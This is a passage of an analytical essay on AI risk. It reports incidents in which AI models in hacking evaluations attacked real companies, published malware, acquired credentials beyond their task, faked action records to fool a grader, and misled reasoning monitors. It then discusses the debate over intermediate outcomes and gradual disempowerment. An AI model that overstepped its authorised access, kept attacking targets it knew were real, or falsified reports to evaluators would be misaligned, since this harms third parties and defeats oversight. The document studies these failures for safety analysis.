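OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each case the model was supposed to attack a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests run by an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open. The usual filters were off, as at OpenAI, but the models still had their safety training.

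The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional one. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026. The third, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

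Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information. In September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth break-in, from January, it said the models were also at fault for being reckless and for interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. When its researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's original decision to stop also became less reassuring, because it continued in most replays.

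Anthropic's search covered 141,006 runs at first and about 481 million records by September, and found only four incidents. Most of those runs never brought a model into contact with a stranger's computer, so the count does not show that models rarely attack when they have the chance.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August and confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Its model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular says the fault was the same one that had affected Anthropic's tests and that the model did not escape from a sealed environment. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta decides when to reduce a model's guardrails. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model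 had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. The model withdrew each time after determining that the company was real, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026).

All these cases involved the same testing company, so they are poor evidence of how often such accidents happen. They are better evidence of how models behave when told to hack and given an open connection. Under those conditions, models from three more developers attacked real organisations, and Gemini held back only after it had already gained access.

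Anthropic's cases were less alarming than OpenAI's in that each model worked alone and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. But nobody noticed them for months, which made them more alarming in that respect. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the intrusions either.

### Newer models and the problem of testing them

Later models behave better in tests. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that the tendency to read evidence selectively had generally weakened across its released models, and it thinks changes in training may be the reason. But Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of this tendency and of recklessness, so part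 of the improvement may come from comparing later models with an unusually bad one.

Safeguards around the model help too. OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This supports the observation, reported by Veiga, that people had disabled some of the guardrails before the models misbehaved. The finding is less reassuring about a future system that someone steals or runs without those protections.

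These improvements are hard to interpret because a model may suspect that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason. Anthropic says that building tests that show how a system will behave in real use is an open research problem. The Mythos 5 case suggests that a model might also do harm because it thinks nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's simulated copy, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, but Mythos 5 had said the same thing while it was on the real internet.

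A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Separate monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found only early signs of the relevant abilities and judged that current systems could not yet bring about a loss of control. After the summer's incidents, the first finding seems too mild for hacking and for cooperation between agents, but the second has held up better. The agents at OpenAI lost their access when people revoked it, and Anthropic reported that none of its models had tried to copy itself out of the test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*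 (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review covered only the danger from AI that automates AI research, not the models' safety in other respects.

### Between a tool and a takeover

During the ExploitGym test, the agents at OpenAI acquired passwords, internet access and one another's help, none of which anyone had assigned to them. An AI that behaved as a tool would have tried the flaw it was given and reported that it did not work. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly what the agents did, since such things are useful for almost any task. The incident also shows that an AI can be dangerous without a grand or hostile goal, because these agents were only trying to pass a test.

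But the agents' interest in power was limited. The agent that coordinated much of the work on fooling the grader, known on the board as PHASEONE[big], hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted control for its own sake, or as much control as possible, would probably not have given up on a company whose systems it could access.

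Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, sometimes under pressure. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. Many of these agents believed they had already failed their own tasks, so they had little to gain by continuing. This is consistent with the argument that an AI resists shutdown only as far as doing so serves its goal. A group of agents could therefore be harder to stop than its individual members, if each will give up its own run to keep a shared project going.

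The break-ins were small by the measures used for loss of control. The damage the companies describe looks far below $1.4 billion, the point at which the Apollo scale begins to count a loss of control as bounded, and people kept running every organisation involved. Most of the harm was reversible, though nobody can make stolen data private again. For some days OpenAI was not effectively directing its agents, but it could switch them off as soon as it understood what they were doing.

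OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators agreed in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since companies now watch their tests more closely and have a strong reason to publish what they find. But people could reconstruct this attack largely because the agents were not hiding from them. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which explained what they were doing and why. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined did contain faked records of an agent's actions, but all the fakes they found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader.

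## The charge that the debate sees only two outcomes

Many people complain that the debate about AI considers only two outcomes, obedient machines and human extinction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit neither, since they were not harmless tools and came nowhere near killing everyone. The complaint can mean different things. Some people mean that the case for extinction goes from "smarter than us" to "kills us" without explaining the steps between. Others mean that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Still others mean that hardly anyone takes seriously both AI's power and the ways society restrains it. Any of these complaints could be right even if the others were wrong.

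### From "smarter than us" to "kills us"

Short versions of the extinction argument leave out a lot. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot sketches the "doomer scenario" in a few sentences: people build systems as smart as PhDs, then one smarter than the smartest human, and great upheaval follows. Believers can be just as brief. According to Arc, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in a recent book that if anyone builds smarter-than-human intelligence, everyone will almost certainly die, and soon.

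Anyone who has met only these versions can reasonably ask why a machine would kill people and how it would do so. Bostrom, Carlsmith and MIRI have all answered these questions at length, though critics dispute their answers. The scenario *AI 2027* narrates the killing. Pinker (2026) describes its ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* An AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It gives them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and spends about three months building factories and solar panels around them. It then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way. Pinker finds this absurd, and a story with so many details is unlikely to come true exactly as told, but it does explain why and how the AI kills people.

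Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, provide some evidence on how people argue in conversation. They used AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the reasoning behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews mostly about science and technology. A typical conclusion rested on four to seven premises. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. But across the whole collection, speakers left unstated about a third of their causal claims, which are claims about how one thing leads to another. The complaint about missing steps therefore has some basis, though it applies to optimists too.

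The charge is strongest against the step from AI holding power to people being dead. Philosophers such as Toby Ord use "existential risk" for more than extinction, including dystopias from which humanity could never recover. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge this broader meaning but propose using the term mainly for extinction, because that is what most people in the current debate discuss. This keeps their analysis simple, but it leaves out permanent AI rule over living people, which the broader meaning could include.

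### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Days after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard found it suspicious that the executives offered a story in which AI brings either total destruction or salvation just as opposition to data centres was growing across the political spectrum and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

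Critics made this argument well before 2026. In 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that the real threat from AI was existing dangers such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. Merchant (2026) adds in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the fear leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit", though companies can also profit from a true warning. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story, but Butler's letter shows that the underlying fear is far older than the industry.

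In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published the same day as Lennard's article, Futrelle (2026) drew the opposite lesson from that month's news and told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Regulation could address both fears together. For example, a law that let inspectors into AI companies could help with both biased software and dangerous agents.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether one worry about AI crowds out another. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes on measures that included how likely they were and how much they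 would matter.

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

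This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias and job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. It also does not measure whether governments and companies act, which is Lennard and Hanna's main concern, because voters can keep worrying about deepfakes even if their parliament spends its time on superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the political version of the argument. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing investment and hype, letting technology executives dominate policy, shifting companies' public statements toward the future and leading politicians to legislate for future systems. They found little support for most of this. For instance, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but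 vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They concede some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but their examples are on the public record.

So the distraction argument looks mostly wrong about public concern and unproven about politics. Both sides can also neglect the outcomes between a wrongful arrest today and human extinction. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), a researcher suggests that one reason is the vivid stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, which are easy to talk about but do not necessarily describe the greatest risk.

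### The missing quadrant

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, present the complaint about extremes as a two-by-two chart. One axis is how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The other is how seriously they take bottlenecks, meaning the laws, professional habits, testing requirements and inertia that slow a technology's effects once it exists.

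| | Take bottlenecks less seriously | Take bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Take AI's potential seriously | Many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics | Kapoor and colleagues' new research organisation, STABL, and a few others |
| Take AI's potential less seriously | – | People who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and want AI to fit them |

Kapoor and colleagues call the view at the top left technological determinism. Its holders think superintelligence will remove bottlenecks, so they see little point in studying them. Some expect a century of progress within a few years. Others expect disaster and see slowing AI's development as the main way to keep people safe. People at the bottom right are good at identifying bottlenecks and using them to slow AI, but they may end up defending the status quo for its own sake. Kapoor and colleagues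 give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

In medicine, for example, a determinist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of existing institutions replies that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with this reply but think the next question is whether testing could become faster without becoming less safe, perhaps by simulating part of it on computers.

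The chart usefully separates what a system can do from how much power people let it have. But it seems to put too many people in the top-left corner. People who campaign to slow AI down rely on law and political pressure, which are brakes, so they must think brakes can work. They expect brakes to fail if society waits until superintelligence exists to use them. Kapoor and colleagues were also launching their own organisation, which gave them a reason to present its corner as neglected, though they describe it as sparse rather than empty.

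The chart classifies people by their assumptions, and people in the top-right corner can still expect different outcomes. One might conclude that institutions will cope, while another might study the same institutions and conclude that they will fail slowly, leaving people alive but with no say.

### Floridi's two churches

Ten years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi had made a similar attack on both camps in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016). He compared the future of AI to a dark room in which people fear monsters when they should turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. He divided the debate into two "churches", which he had described in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). In his account, Singularitarians believe that superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it could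 well dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. AItheists believe that computers only shuffle symbols, so real AI is impossible and there is nothing to worry about.

Floridi thought both sides were wrong and that "good philosophy is almost always in the boring middle". In his view, machines were no smarter than a toaster but outperformed people at more and more tasks, partly because people had rebuilt the world to suit them. A dishwasher can clean dishes well without being smarter than the person who loads it. He thought the danger was that people would misuse such machines, so the problem was "Humanity At Large", or H.A.L., rather than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

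Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known conversation contest by July 2018, and none did. But he also called any concern about superintelligence "laughable", because nobody had any idea how to begin building one. That dismissal looks much weaker now that public models complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. His warning that exponential growth often levels off is still fair. The Next Web (2016) objected that something that has not happened yet can still happen. But Floridi had already granted that superintelligence was logically possible, and argued that a bare possibility is no reason for alarm. Recent progress in AI is a stronger reply to that argument than The Next Web's objection.

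"The middle" can mean different things in this debate. Floridi took a middle position between two views about whether machines could really think. On whether superintelligence would arrive, he was close to one end, and Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, treats him and Bostrom as opposing thinkers. *A Medium Scenario* (2025) uses "medium" for futures in which AI has large effects but does not reach superintelligence, and "high" for those in which superintelligence brings dystopia, utopia or extinction. Permanent AI rule over humans would be a "high" scenario by this definition, although that outcome lies between harmless tools and extinction.

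### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

The podcast study gives some support to the charge of polarisation. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and only 16 (about 8 percent) were neutral. By comparison, 15 percent of conclusions about jobs and about a third of those about human relationships were neutral. These labels describe speakers' attitudes rather than the outcomes they expect, so a pessimist could be worried about something well short of extinction.

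Koçak and colleagues then compared the optimistic arguments about existential risk with the pessimistic ones, and found that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. In each of these pairs they looked for root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the speakers. On average, 40.1 percent of the root disagreements concerned causes, 25.7 percent forecasts, 19.0 percent current facts and 11.1 percent values.

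One pair was LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, that people's own AI assistants will block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and people would have no second chance. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

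Whether AI could cause a contained emergency or only a final catastrophe also depends on whether its failures are recoverable. So people at the two extremes are often arguing about intermediate outcomes without describing them. More evidence could settle some of this disagreement more easily than it could settle a dispute about values.

The study covers guests on a single podcast, and AI models did nearly all of the sorting. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. That supports the extraction of the arguments, but not necessarily the later judgement about which disagreements were roots. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models may have missed some when they tried to reconstruct them.

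### Twelve scenarios and five worlds

Published work already describes outcomes between harmless tools and human extinction. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) sets out twelve possible futures, which Conn summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017). Summaries usually sort these futures by whether they are pleasant or whether superintelligence exists. Sorting them by who decides how people live makes more of the intermediate outcomes visible.

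| Who decides | Tegmark's scenarios |
|---|---|
| An AI | Benevolent dictator (strict rule that most people welcome); protector god (hidden help that leaves people feeling in charge); zookeeper (an AI keeps some people like zoo animals) |
| People, alongside a restricted AI | Enslaved god (people confine a superintelligence and use it); gatekeeper (an AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little) |
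| People, without superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia (no private property and a guaranteed income); 1984 (a surveillance state bans the research); reversion (people give up the technology) |
| People and AIs side by side | Libertarian utopia (property rights keep the peace) |
| No people are left | Conquerors (AIs get rid of humanity); descendants (AIs replace people as their heirs); self-destruction (people destroy themselves first) |

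People survive in nine of the twelve scenarios. Living under the benevolent dictator would feel very different from living under the zookeeper, but in both cases an AI makes the important decisions. Foro CILAC's *The 12 scenarios in which we could live* compares the zookeeper's captives to endangered pandas. The enslaved god scenario leaves people in charge, but its effects would depend on which people controlled the AI.

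*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, gives a shorter list of outcomes. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and AI disappoints, somewhat as nuclear power did. In "Futurama", AI matters as much as the industrial revolution but remains a tool, and most people are better off. "AI-Dystopia" has much the same technology, but with mass surveillance, huge job losses and a tiny rich elite. It also lacks a traditional defence against tyranny, because machines carry out orders that a human soldier or clerk might refuse. In "Singularia", superintelligent AIs act like benevolent gods, and in "Paperclipalypse", they cause human extinction.

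A commenter on the post thought the five worlds explained why two groups of critics cannot agree. One group is trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, and the other is trying to get Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse. This fits the dispute about distraction well, because each group is asking a reasonable question about a world where the other's question hardly comes up.

The five worlds still leave a large gap. Once AIs are superintelligent, the only outcomes are benevolent gods or extinction, and no world covers cruel, careless or indifferent rule over survivors. In the comments, the physicist John Preskill asked about a missing world in which people become cyborgs. Another reader wanted a future of rapid change so mixed that people would disagree about whether it was good. Aaronson and Barak had already said they were focusing on extreme cases and that the real future might mix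 the worlds or move from one to another.

Tegmark's map fills more of this gap, but it lists end states with little about how people would reach them. Neither map has an obvious place for a botnet that does enormous damage before engineers clean it up, or for a society that still holds elections while machines make more and more of its decisions. The labels also don't show whether people could change their situation. A popular AI dictator that voters could dismiss would be very different from an equally popular one that they couldn't.

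### Whether a middle outcome would last

People at both ends of the debate can answer that the outcomes in between are temporary. Those who expect extinction think an AI that rules over people will eventually want the resources they are using, which is how the prosperous period in *AI 2027* ends. In a comment on the five worlds, Yudkowsky argued that this does not require a single mad goal such as making paperclips. An AI might have thousands of desires, 90 percent of them easy to satisfy. If satisfying the rest would use up all the nearby galaxies, and none of the AI's desires is for people to live happily, humanity is still an obstacle.

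Barak replied that Yudkowsky was assuming very strong goals. Most people would recoil from a goal that used up all the Earth's resources, however noble it was, and humanity has become more careful about preserving other species. An AI that could not foresee the distant future would have a similar reason for caution, since it might later need something it had destroyed. This is a decent argument against extinction, but it gives little reason to expect that humans would stay free. People who protect a species often confine it to a reserve, so if Barak is right, the result may still be Tegmark's zookeeper scenario.

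Optimists expect the slide to go the other way, back towards using AI as a tool. If LeCun is right about countermeasures, a serious AI disaster would lead to repairs and better defences that make this return possible. This is plausible for an emergency that leaves governments and engineers able to act, as the break-ins of 2026 did, but much less plausible for permanent AI rule, because the people who would have to make the repairs would no longer have the authority.

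There may also be no early disaster to learn from. In the usual version of Paperclipalypse, as Aaronson and Barak describe it, the AIs pretend to be docile until they can win, so they need not first raise the alarm by killing a few thousand people. The agents at Hugging Face did raise an alarm, but they were not trying to hide.

Even an unstable outcome could last a long time. If an AI government had a 2 percent chance each year of turning on its subjects and killing them, it would last 50 years on average, and a child born in its first year would have about a 20 percent chance of reaching the age of 80 under it. What people could do and whom they had to obey would matter a great deal to them during those years, and they might still find a way out, even if the outcome might count as delayed extinction over a long enough timescale.

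Bender and Decca Muldowney reject a different kind of middle ground, about whether to use AI. That dispute is about how people should act now and doesn't settle which futures are possible. Someone could refuse ever to use a chatbot and still think permanent AI rule is more likely than extinction.

None of this makes a middle outcome the most likely one. If one engineer says a dam will hold and another says it will burst, a small leak isn't the most likely result merely because it lies between their forecasts. The number of scenarios in which people survive doesn't show how likely survival is, either. People survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but this doesn't give humanity a 75 percent chance of survival. If a writer added ten ways for an AI to kill everyone, most of the scenarios would end in extinction, but the danger would be the same.

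## Losing influence gradually, without a takeover

The imaginary city that handed its food supply to an AI became helpless even though the AI never resisted anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the same thing could happen to whole societies, and call it gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and customers replace people with AI because it does each job better or for less money, and after enough replacements people no longer influence how their society runs. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and even if the systems are aligned with their operators, so Kulveit and colleagues think solving alignment would not be enough to prevent it.

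The argument that people could lose influence gradually depends on why large institutions serve them as well as they do. One reason is that people can vote, sue and take their money elsewhere. Institutions also need people's work, which gives rulers and employers a reason to keep them fed, educated and reasonably content, even where nobody votes. A king who let his peasants starve would soon have lost his grain and his army. AI could make votes and purchases count for less, and it could also remove the need for human work.

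### The economy, culture and the state

Employers depend on workers, who can quit or strike, and on customers, most of whom live on wages. If AI does most of the work, quitting or striking no longer threatens employers. As wages shrink, companies make a growing share of their sales to each other, and a firm might do very well by making chips and power stations while making little that people want. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a manager who keeps human staff out of loyalty loses business to competitors who replace theirs with AI.

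Culture has depended on people even more, because until recently people had to make and pass on every song, sermon and slogan. This limited how harmful an idea could be and still last. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members were celibate, had thousands of followers in the nineteenth-century United States and now have only a handful. AI systems can write and spread material without having children or growing food, so an idea that is bad for people can now survive even if the people who hold it die out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that criticises much of the argument, accepts this point.

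Governments need people to pay taxes, carry out orders and, if necessary, fight. They can refuse, and some governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on a crowd. Refusal would threaten a state less if it used AI for policing, paperwork and lawmaking, and relied on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a state as effective but giving citizens no real way to take part.

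A loss in one of these areas makes the others harder to defend. Suppose a parliament considers a law that would let people appeal to a human when a bank's AI refuses them a loan. The banks have grown rich by using AI and can pay for a campaign against the law. AI systems write most of the campaign's articles, and many voters hear the same arguments from AI companions they trust. A ministry asks its own AI to assess the bill, and the AI accurately reports that human review would slow lending and reduce tax revenue. The bill fails, and the banks dismiss their last loan officers. When someone proposes a similar law five years later, hardly anyone still understands lending well enough to argue for it.

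### A state that no longer lives on wages

An example with invented figures illustrates the effect on a government. A country taxes wages at 30 percent. AI then takes over much of the work, total wages fall by half, and the profits of AI companies rise sharply.

| Annual revenue, in billions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 30 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 10 | 240 |
| Other taxes | 30 | 30 |
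| Total | 100 | 300 |

In a hypothetical country, taxes on wages have fallen from 60 percent of the budget to 10 percent. The finance minister can spend 5 billion on health and training, which would raise wages by 10 percent. Before the shift, this would have brought in an extra 6 billion in tax, more than it cost. Now it would bring in only 3 billion. Spending the same 5 billion on power stations that raise AI companies' profits by 10 percent would have brought in an extra 1 billion in tax before the shift, and would bring in 24 billion now.

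The force of threats changes in the same way. A month-long general strike used to cost the government 5 percent of its annual revenue in lost wage taxes alone, and now costs it less than 1 percent. But if half the AI industry threatens to move abroad, 40 percent of revenue is at risk, so a minister who cares only about revenue will listen to the companies.

The loss of wage taxes removes one reason for a government to serve voters but leaves others in place. Most ministers want to stay in office, and nothing in the table takes away anyone's vote. Pensioners pay little wage tax and rarely strike, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. The courts and the constitution could stay as they were, and voters could demand that the government spend its new revenue on them, which it could afford to do.

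Those other reasons may be less secure than they look. Pensioners live among working relatives who vote and expect to grow old themselves, and a government that cancelled elections would need soldiers and officials to cooperate. In the invented country, machines might do their work. The vote would then protect people only if whoever instructed the machines respected the result.

States that live on oil are a partial precedent. In Qatar, citizens pay no income tax and are among the richest people in the world, while the emir appoints the government. Qatar was not a democracy before the oil, so it shows that a state can keep its citizens rich without giving them much say, but not that new revenue takes away a say they already have. Norway already had a strong parliament when companies found oil in its waters in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. This suggests that strong institutions can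 survive a new source of revenue, although Norway still needs its citizens to staff the army and the tax office.

### Richer and still without a say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though their living standards may rise. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably get what they need to live.

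People in the invented country used to take home 140 billion a year after tax. They now take home 70 billion in wages, but the government can easily afford to pay them another 150 billion in benefits, which brings their total income to 220 billion, over 50% more than before. They are richer than their parents but have much less bargaining power, because about two-thirds of their income comes from a government that could cut the payments and lose almost no revenue.

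Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a forum post that introduced the paper, asked whether a peaceful decline of this kind might be good. Aristocrats lost much of their influence in the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But their descendants became citizens with the same rights as everyone else, and the people who gained influence were also human. It is unclear whether humans would have any such standing among AI systems. If they had none, their comfort would depend on someone else's goodwill, which philosophers call domination.

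*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. This is a fair objection to treating every delegated decision as a loss. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps control of their life because they chose the surgeon and can refuse the next operation. People in the invented country would need some equivalent of those powers.

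### Dependence through competition, and collapse through accumulated harm

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar process, which they call the erosion of control. It starts with the kind of competition that made the cautious freight company drop its approval rule. AI-run operations soon move so fast that only more AI can keep up, and systems that once wrote emails come to supervise departments and supply chains. As in the city with the automated food supply, people then can't take over again, and switching the systems off would do too much harm. Governments can't withdraw AI from their armed forces either, because a rival might keep using it. Each decision seems sensible, but together they leave people "on the periphery of their own economic order".

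The two accounts are compatible, but the dependence runs in opposite directions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people relying on AI so heavily that they can't switch it off, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that need people so little that they stop serving them. Either could happen alone. A country might be unable to run its hospitals without AI while its government still relied on taxes on wages and feared strikes. Or people might keep the skills to run everything themselves, but nobody with money or authority would have any reason to employ them. Both together would be worse, because people would have lost the ability to manage without AI as well as the means to bargain.

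In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread in democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For instance, a country whose citizens believe nothing they read will struggle to organise a response to a blackout.

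Kasirzadeh's scenario involves visible failures, whereas gradual disempowerment could proceed while public services worked well and incomes rose. This matters for prevention because a series of disasters gives people reasons to act that steady prosperity does not. Her account also identifies a shared concern for critics who worry about present harms and those who worry about extinction, because today's wrongful arrests and deepfakes could be early parts of the process she describes.

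Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. One large sell order set off a chain of sales by trading algorithms, and almost $1 trillion of market value disappeared. The crash and rebound took less than half an hour, but traders had spent years handing their work to the algorithms. The episode shows how a slow handover can lead to a sudden failure, but it is a poor example of lasting loss of control, because prices recovered the same day and regulators could investigate. Chin also notes that developers can try to remove a model's ability to help with biological weapons, but they can hardly remove the general usefulness that allows it to displace people. Most precautions would therefore have to come later, in how companies and governments use AI.

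### Owners, advisers and regulators

A common objection is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if human work became worthless and AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the people who own capital. AI advisers could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems did earn something, governments could tax away more than half of it. On this view, the likely result is that a few people become extremely rich, which is worrying, but humans would still hold the wealth.

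Kulveit replied in the discussion below the essay that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another commenter added that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve, and in an automated economy nearly everyone is in the pensioner's position. Kulveit also doubted that a formal title brings real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in the taxes and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has neither power.

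A reader rightly objected that British kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI in France. This suggests that people in power usually notice when they are losing it and fight back. That is only partly reassuring, because the kings lost power anyway.

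The essay's strongest argument is that if alignment is solved, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China could act to avoid losing power. They could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser whether their present course will leave them powerless, and they would have strong reason to listen. There are few enough of them to reach an agreement, and AI could help them verify it. The essay therefore guesses that if alignment were solved, the disempowerment of everyone would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate comes from rough notes, not a calculation. The reasoning behind it is sound for those few dozen people, but they would have no particular reason to use the advice to benefit others, such as former loan officers.

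Whether ordinary people would get honest advice depends partly on what they choose. The essay describes a market where companies sell AI that flatters users because users prefer it, and where warnings about lost influence make a product less popular. It also describes a world where AI systems seek no power but spend more than 99 percent of the resources they control on worthless projects of their own. People would still have to use these systems, because the remainder would be more than people could earn without them. The essay presents this scenario as coherent but not very likely, partly because millions of capable AI systems could work on alignment for years while it unfolded. They would probably either fix such faults or turn out to be dangerous in a more familiar way.

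Governments have also restrained powerful companies before. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, which dominated the country's oil business. The essay notes that there are only a few large AI companies to regulate. But the US government did not depend on Standard Oil for most of its income or use the company's products to draft its legal case. Regulating AI companies looks quite feasible at the start of the process and much harder once they supply 80 percent of the government's budget, as they do in the invented country.

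This weakens another of the essay's arguments, that a gradual problem can wait until people understand it better. People do learn from a slow process, and better AI may help them respond, but they may also be losing the power to respond over the same years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded authority.

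### The social response that gradual scenarios leave out

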